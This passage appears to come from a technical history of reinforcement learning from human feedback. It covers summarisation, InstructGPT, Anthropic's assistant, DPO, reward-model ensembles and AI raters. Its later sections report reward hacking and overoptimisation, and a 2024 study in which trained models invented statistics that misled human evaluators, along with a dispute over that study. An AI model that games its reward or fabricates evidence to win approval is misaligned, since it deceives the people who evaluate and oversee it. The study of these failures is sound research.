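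In a 2019 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce the text that raters would like least. The instructions had told raters to mark sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output" and suggested that any rater should have been able to stop the run. The penalty for straying from natural text kept the output fluent but had no bearing on its quality, and a reward model trained on what people prefer can also be used to find what they most dislike.

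Summarization went wrong even without a sign error in the code. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96 percent of Reddit posts, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences slightly better.

The model copied selectively. It began its summary with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time overall, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "okay". Copied summaries were also more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copied Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 from a model that had learned from human-written examples and paraphrased badly.

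Copying may have been the model's easiest way to be truthful, since raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. That doesn't explain why people would rank three copied sentences above a decent human summary. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters can work fast by looking mainly for copying, and that the researchers had failed to catch this as labels came in during training. The raters of Pong and Breakout had done something similar when they rewarded hitting the ball.

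### Summaries again, then instructions, then conversation

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues, a team led by Christiano that included Amodei, returned to Reddit summaries and mainly changed how they worked with raters. They sent out comparisons in large batches, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the raters' judgments against those of the researchers. Raters agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

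"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020) used about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters with PPO. Each model first learned from human-written summaries, and the KL penalty used this supervised version as its reference instead of raw GPT. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only on human-written examples. Length explains part of this preference, because the PPO-trained models wrote longer summaries. With length held equal, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent.

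InstructGPT, described in a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues, was no longer restricted to one task. Christiano was again an author, and Jan Leike, who had also co-written the 2017 paper, was one of two team leads. The prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API, who wanted stories, answers, rewritten paragraphs and lists of ideas. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model could learn from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties.

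OpenAI trained InstructGPT policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with PPO, using the scores of one 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion version to the 175-billion GPT-3. The researchers had hired and instructed the raters, and customers had written most of the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, both of which favour InstructGPT. But when the team checked, a separate group of raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

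A month after that paper, Bai and colleagues, including Amodei and Brown, published Anthropic's version. Raters held open-ended conversations with the model. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, or, when trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The paper's three batches of data total about 162,000 comparisons, and the last batch came from models that the team retrained roughly every week. Training again used PPO, on policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Instead of training the model on written demonstrations, the team trained it to behave as though it had a helpful example conversation in its prompt.

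Raters preferred the final assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this figure because the test wasn't adversarial and may not reflect real tasks. Their raters also agreed with the researchers only about 63 percent of the time, well below the rate Stiennon and colleagues had achieved. A more informative result is that this training improved the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on standard language tests without examples, but lowered the scores of small models.

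| | Task | Human comparisons | Policy size (parameters) | Authors from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Style; summaries | 5,000; 60,000 (best of four) | 774 million | Christiano, Brown, Amodei |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Reddit summaries | 65,000 pairs | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Christiano, Amodei |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Customers' instructions | 33,000 rankings of 4 to 9 | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Christiano, Leike |
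| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Conversation | 162,000 pairs | 13 million to 52 billion | Amodei, Brown |

### Was the 2017 paper the origin?

People often describe the Atari paper as the origin of RLHF, and the table is the best evidence for this. Each of the four papers shares at least two authors with the 2017 paper, and their procedures also descend from it. Ziegler et al. write that they ask for comparisons "following" the 2017 paper, Stiennon et al. adapt that procedure, and Ouyang et al. and Bai et al. both say they follow Stiennon et al. The InstructGPT paper describes the method as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games".

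*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which shares four authors with the InstructGPT paper, including Christiano, gives a different account of this history. It traces its reward modelling to learning to rank, the field that trains search engines on which results people prefer, and mentions the work on simulated agents in a single sentence, as "a related line of research". The Anthropic paper does not mention the Atari work in its section on related research. Even the InstructGPT paper says that the summarisation work was influenced by earlier uses of human feedback in dialogue, translation and other language tasks.

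In 2012 Sugiyama and colleagues applied learning from preferences to dialogue systems, and the 2017 paper cites them as predecessors. Around 2017 several groups were training translation systems on what they called bandit feedback, where the system receives a user's reaction to one translation but no information about how the user would have reacted to others. Some of this work simulated the user. Nguyen and colleagues (2017) distorted BLEU, an automatic score that compares a translation with a reference, to imitate the errors of human judges, much as later researchers did with the synthetic oracle. In 2018 Kreutzer and colleagues learned a reward for translation from actual human judgements.

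The closest work was on summarisation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) cites two of the bandit-feedback papers and APRIL, a system that combined preference learning with reinforcement learning to produce summaries. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the 2019 work fitted a reward function to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and then trained a policy on it. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained on ROUGE, the usual automatic score. The GPT-2 paper describes Böhm and colleagues' work as concurrent; the main differences are that Böhm and colleagues used ratings instead of comparisons and did not fine-tune large language models.

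Several parts of the later method also came from outside the 2017 paper. The KL penalty came from Jaques and colleagues, the pretrained starting point from language modelling, and the preference formula from statistics. The 2017 paper claimed only to have scaled up an existing approach.

On this evidence, the 2017 paper is the origin of RLHF in the sense that the systems that led to InstructGPT and to Anthropic's assistant took their procedure from it, often through its own authors. It was not the first work to train a language system on human judgement, which had been done for dialogue at least five years earlier, or the first to propose learning the reward. It is harder to say whether text researchers would have arrived at the same method alone. Böhm and colleagues' paper makes that likely for summaries, but a general assistant also needed a very large pretrained model. The GPT-3 models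 that InstructGPT started from came out of a 2020 paper whose first author, Tom Brown, had also co-written the 2017 paper.

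## What became of each design choice

Language model developers kept the core of the 2017 method, in which people compare two items and a formula turns their choices into scores. They changed or dropped most of the rest, and researchers have since brought some of it back.

| Choice in 2017 | What happened in language-model training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two items | Kept | Easier for people than writing ideal answers |
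| Bradley–Terry loss | Kept | Needs only differences between scores |
| Separate reward model | Kept in RLHF, absent in DPO | The policy's own probabilities can serve as scores |
| Feedback throughout training | Replaced by one batch or several rounds | Updating a large model is expensive |
| Average of three reward models | Mostly dropped, revived in research | Memory and computing cost |
| Showing raters the pairs on which models disagree | Dropped in 2018, revived by 2026 | Cheaper ways to measure disagreement |
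| 10 percent allowance for random answers | Mostly dropped | Little effect when scores are close |
| A reward at every step | Replaced by one score per response, revived for reasoning | Quality often depends on the whole text |
| A sentence or two of instructions per task | Replaced by long guidelines and rubrics | Harder judgements |
| Human raters | Partly replaced by AI raters and programs | Cost, and answers that a program can check |

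### The formula and its missing constant

Language-model training uses the Bradley–Terry formula almost unchanged. The formula still does not determine a constant added to the reward, and in a language model this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This does not harm the policy, because the constant adds the same amount to the reward for every response to a given prompt.

Training on comparisons leaves a constant in the reward undetermined. This causes trouble when a program combines several reward models, because one may score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another for no reason. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. To reward factual summaries, they instead used a model trained on individual labels to judge whether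 one text follows from another, which leaves no constant undetermined.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps the loss and trains the policy on it directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference model ρ reweighted by the reward:

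$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible response to the prompt, which is impractical. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The key step is to put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same term β ln *Z*(*x*), and it cancels. The probability that a person prefers response *y*₁ to *y*₂ then depends only on quantities that a program can compute:

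$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}, \qquad g = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)}$$

DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and adjusts it to give a high probability to people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and the model has become three times as likely as the reference to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the other. The gap *g* is 0.1 × ln 6, or 0.18, and the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 54 percent. To reach 73 percent, the model would have to shift the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of 22,000 from the reference. With β at 1, a factor of 2.7 would be enough. So β still controls how far the model moves from the reference for a given strength of preference.

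The cancelled term is constant for a given prompt, and comparisons leave this kind of constant undetermined. That ambiguity was a hazard in the robot tasks, but the derivation here depends on it. The same step would have failed on the 2017 clips because two clips almost always began in different situations, each with its own *Z*, so the unknown terms would not have cancelled.

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. The evidence for conversation is weaker because Rafailov and colleagues could not get good results from the PPO-trained dialogue model they had found. As a stand-in for PPO, they used a learned reward model to pick the best of 128 responses.

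More recent evidence favours keeping the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues tried updating a policy directly from new comparisons. The best version beat ordinary offline RLHF but did not come close to their system with a reward model. One likely advantage of a reward model is that it can score responses no rater has seen, while a policy trained directly on comparisons learns only from the pairs in its data.

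### Old labels, new responses and new labels

The original form of DPO uses offline feedback, which had led to endless rallies in Pong. Stiennon and colleagues had already returned to offline feedback in 2020. They gathered labels in several batches but trained each policy against a fixed reward model, and this still worked well.

Pretraining explains much of the difference. A pretrained model already writes both good and bad summaries, so labels on those cover much of what the trained model will write later. Labels on an untrained Pong agent's play would include few rallies, because the agent almost never plays one.

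The KL penalty keeps the trained model only somewhat close to the labelled text. At a divergence of 10, a typical response is thousands of times as likely under the new model as under the old, so the labels may include only a few examples of similar text. Offline feedback therefore works for a while and then fails as training continues.

Studies of online and offline feedback use the word "online" in two ways. In 2017 it meant collecting new labels on new behaviour. Much of the later literature uses it to mean generating new responses and scoring them with a reward model trained on old labels, which is offline feedback in the 2017 sense.

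Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of training on new responses. They used the same set of comparisons to train a policy directly on the stored responses and to train a preference model that judged new responses from the policy. On four public datasets, training on new responses gave generally better results at the same KL divergence and a higher peak.

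Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap between online training and training on stored responses arose because the stored responses were too narrow in range or too low in quality, but neither theory convincingly explained it. Larger policies did not close the gap either. The policies trained on stored responses were better at telling which of two responses people preferred but worse at writing good ones. Stored data worked better when it came from a model close to the policy's starting point, a setup that imitates the first stage of online training. A larger preference model, rather than people, judged the responses in these experiments, and the researchers did not use state-of-the-art models.

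New labels help as well. Bai and colleagues noticed that their reward models were poor at distinguishing between very good responses, because the original data contained few of them. Their frequently retrained models produced more of these responses, and raters clearly preferred the policies trained on the new data to those trained on the static set. *LIONs* (2024) found that training a small model on 10,000 pairs sampled from the current model made it perform about as well on chat benchmarks as one trained by DPO on 100,000 stored pairs. The paper suggests that a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge from pairs of its own responses.

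Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model, followed by a new policy. With one round, the true score collapsed once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence, although most of the gain came in the first three rounds and a small amount of overoptimisation remained.

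Two of their results bear on details of the 2017 system:

- Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked better than using only the newest. The 2017 Atari system had discarded all but the latest 3,000.
- Starting the policy afresh from the supervised model in each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round often could not recover once it had learned to exploit the reward model.

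The 2017 agents continued training without restarting, but their reward models changed in small steps throughout, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran thousands of updates against each fixed reward model. Wolf and colleagues' models were also tiny by current standards, with 410 million parameters in the policy.

Asghari and colleagues came closest to testing the 2017 schedule on a language model. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 prompts, and compared four ways of learning from the same number of choices:

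1. Offline: collect every choice on the starting model's responses, then train.
2. Periodic: retrain from the start after every 25,600 choices, using responses from the latest policy.
3. Online: update the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.
4. Online with selected questions: do the same, but ask about the pairs of responses whose outcome is most uncertain.

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method. The fourth method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method's results with 200,000. The continuous schedule that Christiano and colleagues recommended was therefore far more efficient than collecting labels once, even when training started from a pretrained model.

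Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the learning rule. The rule scales each response's update by *p* − ½, where *p* is the predicted probability that the response beats its partner. If *p* is 0.7 for one response, its update is scaled by +0.2 and its partner's by −0.2. The change adds a small positive number to both scales, so that on balance the model reinforces what it writes.

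They also measured the KL divergence from a running average of the policy's recent parameters rather than from a fixed reference model, so their penalty is more like the TRPO limit used in 2017 than InstructGPT's penalty.

In this experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stood in for people. It both made the choices and judged the final results, so a policy that exploited one of its quirks would have scored well. The report's headline figure, a thousandfold gain at a million choices, comes from extrapolating fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiment.

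Continuous feedback has remained rare because of the money and time it requires. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) justifies large, infrequent batches by the expense of updating a language model, and people also need time to label. Accounts differ on how common repeated rounds are. Wolf and colleagues describe them as widely adopted in industry, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits them with significant improvements to Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes most existing implementations as offline. Both can be true, because academic groups usually reuse public datasets, while a company with its own raters can ask them about its newest model.

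### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging three reward models took little compute because each was a small network. A reward model for text may have billions of parameters, and running several for every response multiplies the memory and time required. Researchers returned to ensembles in 2023 because a policy trained long enough against one reward model learns to exploit that model's errors.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

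$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}$$

Suppose three models give a strange response scores of 1, 1 and 7, and an ordinary good response 2, 2 and 2. Averaging gives 3 and 2, so the strange response scores higher because of one model's error. Taking the lowest score gives 1 and 2, and subtracting λ times the variance from the average, with λ at 0.5, gives −1 and 2. Both methods favour the good response.

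A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores, and in one set of experiments the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They generated up to 12,500 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted score. With the noisy labels, the true score eventually fell under averaging but not under the two cautious methods. All three methods usually beat a single reward model. In PPO training, the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty, but 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

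The 2017 system used the weakest of the three ways of combining reward models, though it needed a strong one less because new labels kept correcting the models. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random sample of the comparisons. Coste and colleagues instead trained every model on all the data, after finding that smaller training sets made the models worse.

Ensembles help only if their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size by pretraining five language models and fine-tuning each five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to share errors, so ensembles drawn from different runs worked better. Some faults still appeared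 in every member, and the policy exploited them.

In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble from several small output layers on one shared network, and matched the performance of a full ensemble with much less computation. If Eisenstein and colleagues are right, this design has a problem, because its members have everything except the last layer in common and so should share many errors.

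### Choosing which responses to compare

Asghari and colleagues revived the 2017 rule for choosing pairs, which Ibarz and colleagues had abandoned, and got much better results. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. An ensemble predicts the outcome of each pair, and the program requests feedback on the pair whose predictions vary most.

The ensemble has 100 members instead of three. They are all small networks on top of one shared model, and together they add less than 5 percent to its parameters. The ensemble is used only to choose questions, so errors that its members share matter less than they would if it also supplied the reward.

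In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The least useful pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since choosing between them would teach the reward model almost nothing. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning. Comparing responses to the same prompt probably helps too. In 2017, two clips could differ in everything, including their starting situation, so disagreement between the reward predictors may often have reflected an odd situation instead of a useful question.

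The best way to encourage exploration remains unsettled. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang (2026) argues that existing ways of rewarding exploration rely on quantities that are hard to estimate from limited comparisons, so the policy may give up too early on kinds of response it has rarely tried. Zhang instead proposes a bonus for uncertain regions, calculated from the comparisons already collected.

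### Rater mistakes

The reward models in Rafailov et al., Coste et al., Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. all use the plain formula, without the 2017 paper's allowance for random answers, even though people agree less about text than about robots. Coste et al. put typical agreement between raters at 60 to 75 percent.

If people agree only about 73 percent of the time, most pairs differ by about one point. At that gap, the allowance for rater error makes little difference, and the basic formula already accounts for the disagreement. The allowance would still help when a tired rater gets an obvious pair wrong, but developers can also catch these mistakes by checking raters' work, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

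### One score per response, and the return of steps

If a biography is good except for one wrong date, a single score for the whole response penalises every word in it. A rater could instead mark the date, which would give the model more direct feedback on errors of this kind. This would not work for faults in the text as a whole, such as a summary that misses the point.

Reasoning problems lie in between, because a long solution can go wrong at an identifiable step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an OpenAI team that included Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, trained a reward model on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps in mathematical solutions. The team used the model to choose the best of many candidate solutions to each problem in a set of competition problems. The chosen solution was correct for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for a reward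 model trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The team did not train a policy on the reward model.

Training a policy on step rewards has proved harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, lists it among its failed attempts in the report on its R1 reasoning model (January 2025). DeepSeek found that steps are difficult to define and to check automatically, and that a policy can exploit a model trained to score steps.

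Giving one score at the end of the response has also simplified the learning algorithm. TRPO, A2C and PPO all estimate which actions deserve credit, but this matters less when the only reward comes at the end. Asghari and colleagues used a variant of REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method.

### From human raters to rubrics and programs

The 2017 contractors needed only a sentence or two of instructions per task, because a goal like "move to the right" needs little explanation. Judging whether an answer is helpful takes much more explanation, so developers wrote longer guidelines for people, and these also worked as prompts for language models. In its 2022 work on constitutional AI, Anthropic had a model compare responses for harmlessness by following written principles, and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human contribution to such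 methods as a text rubric for the AI rater.

AI raters are sensitive to the wording of that rubric. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO using people and GPT-4 with two different prompts:

| Judge | Share preferring DPO's summary to PPO's |
|---|---|
| People | 58% |
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked which is more concise | 54% |

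With the first prompt, GPT-4 would have picked the wrong winner because it chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. But on individual pairs it agreed with people 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias toward length does not, and a policy trained on those labels would learn it.

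When a correct answer is easy to define, a program can give the reward and no rater is needed. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 this way, using programs that checked whether a mathematical answer was correct or whether code ran properly, along with a reward for using the right format. It left out learned reward models because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. For these tasks, DeepSeek returned to the programmed reward that the 2017 paper set out to replace.

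Learned reward models are still used where nobody can write a program to check the answer. The final stage of R1's training combined such programs with reward models for general requests, to capture what users want. Moonshot AI's report on its Kimi K2 model (July 2025) describes a similar division. Programs check what they can, and for open-ended tasks the model itself compares pairs of responses using written rubrics. This keeps the pairwise comparison from the 2017 paper but replaces the human judge with a model.

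The makers of the largest commercial models publish little about this stage of training, so it is harder to tell how far those models follow this pattern. Asghari and colleagues show that a leading laboratory was still studying learned reward models for general prompts in 2026. They expect comparisons to become too difficult for unaided people as responses grow more complex, and suggest that people could instead check an AI system's written reasons for preferring one response.

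### The method returns to games

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the language-model procedure to a video game, the kind of task it came from. The researchers trained an agent to play part of Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game in which players run across an island to one of three launch pads. They wanted the agent to choose the same pad every time, seeing only the screen.

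A 103-million-parameter network first learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads 56 percent of the time, and further training on 300 selected recordings raised this to 89 percent. A random agent rarely left the starting area, so without imitation there would have been no useful behavior to compare.

The reward model started as a copy of the agent, as in RLHF for language models. Trained on about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90 percent of unseen ones correctly and did better than a version that used random features of the screen. The comparisons came from a program that ranked runs by the pad they reached and then by speed. Each run received one score at the end, and the agent learned through REINFORCE. Training needed no KL penalty, probably because the researchers adjusted only the last layer of the network.

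Training towards the left pad worked well, but training towards the right pad, which looked equally hard, succeeded only about 40 percent of the time after a day of play. The selected recordings had taught the agent narrow habits. Only 1 percent of the runs that reached the right pad began at starting points on the right, and from those points the agent rarely earned the reward it was supposed to learn from. Jelley and colleagues fixed this by first training the agent to imitate the 20 percent of its own runs that the reward model scored highest.

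## The same failures in language models

The agents in the 2017 and 2018 experiments misbehaved for four reasons. The reward model was wrong about situations that no rater had judged, clips misled the raters, raters rewarded something other than the task, and the training set-up rewarded the wrong behaviour. Researchers have since reported all four problems in language models. The evidence is best for errors in the reward model, because researchers can measure them with a synthetic oracle. The evidence for the other three comes mainly from one disputed experiment, a company's account of its own mistake and scattered reports.

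### Reward models outside their data

On Atari, researchers could see a reward model failing by plotting the game's real score, but text has no such score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

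They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fitted the gold score:

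$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α sets how steeply the true score climbs at the start, and β sets how soon it begins to fall. In the best-of-*n* formula, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score rises by 1.25 to its peak at *d* = 2.5, then returns to its starting value at *d* = 5. With reinforcement learning, the policy loses everything it gained once *d* reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. A developer who sees only the small model's score can't tell that the true score has passed its peak.

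The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the two constants reflect two kinds of error. One is random noise added to the true score. Choosing responses with high scores then partly favors those whose noise happens to be high. If the noise has half the variance of the true score, the true score rises by only two thirds of a point, on average, for each point the reward model predicts. Simple noise like this makes the gains smaller than predicted, but it can't make the true score fall. They attribute most of the fall to the other kind of error, which occurs on responses unlike any in the training data. The endless Pong rallies were an example. This division is their interpretation, and they didn't test it separately.

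Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but training on the same comparisons four times changed nothing. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same divergence. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that more capable models don't find more loopholes, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold for a model that can deliberately manipulate its reward model.

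According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), later researchers found a similar rise and fall in DPO, which degrades at high divergence even though it trains no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, using a simple picture in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of *m* such draws lies about σ√(2 ln *m*) above the average. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, and a policy with a divergence of *K* can do no better than if it picked the best of roughly *e*^*K*. The gain therefore has a ceiling:

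$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. With *p* at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data's part of this ceiling by a little under 40 percent. Letting the policy drift much further than ln(*pM*) buys nothing and risks overoptimisation.

They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak score with clean labels, and about 95 to 96 percent when simulated rater noise had changed a third of the labels. It fitted far better than a straight line or a square root. The evidence against a plain logarithm is weaker, because the logarithm did about as well for the smallest model. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels and trained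 no policy, instead picking or reweighting responses that a fixed model had already written.

One can also calculate exactly how much reward the best policy under a KL penalty gains. If λ is the weight of the penalty and π the best policy, then ln(π/ρ) equals *r*/λ minus a constant, and averaging this under π and under the reference model ρ and subtracting gives

$$\text{gain} = \lambda\,\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) + D_{\text{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

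The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this result to estimate what a policy loses by training on learned rewards, but it assumes that the errors in those rewards average out to zero. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a reward model that consistently favours flattery or length.

All this work leaves out the same failures as the 2017 experiments with the oracle. The gold model's judgment is correct by definition, so the experiments can't show what happens when an evaluator is fooled or prefers the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

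### Evaluators who could not check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks, then asked human evaluators to judge answers the models wrote before and after the training.

In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

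The reward for the programs came from a simple automatic check. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. After training, evaluators approved more answers in all three set-ups, while the share of answers that were actually correct barely changed:

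| Reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, automatic check | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators were wrong on 58.5 percent of all answers after training, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument.

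In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and dispute the original paper's conclusion. They found that the reward models for the question task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received a passage cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions had become unanswerable. Without the information needed to answer correctly, the policy could only learn to sound right. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

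They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they truncated the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy didn't improve, and something about the older model or the prompt contributed to the earlier fall in accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

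Wen and colleagues answer in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check a long document either. The second point is only partly fair, because a rater who has no time to read the whole passage can still look something up in it, which the reward model could not do. The experiment therefore shows that training against a judge who can't see the evidence produces answers that also fool people who can see it but are short of time. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

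Read in that narrower way, it matches the robot hand closely:

| | Grasping, 2017 | Questions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge saw | Flat video from one camera | An argument without the passage |
| What the judge could not check | Whether the hand touched the object | Whether the passage supported the argument |
| The easy way to a high score | Put the hand in front of the object | Argue fluently, with invented evidence |
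| What helped | White lines that showed depth | The full passage, along with a newer model |

The two cases differ in two ways. The robot could have learned to grasp, whereas the language model mostly lacked the text it needed to answer. OpenAI's raters also judged the robot during training, so they rewarded the trick themselves, while Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged the language model only after training. The model had learned to score well with a reward model, and its arguments then persuaded people whose judgments it had never trained on. This makes the language model result more worrying than the robot's, if it holds up in a sounder set-up.

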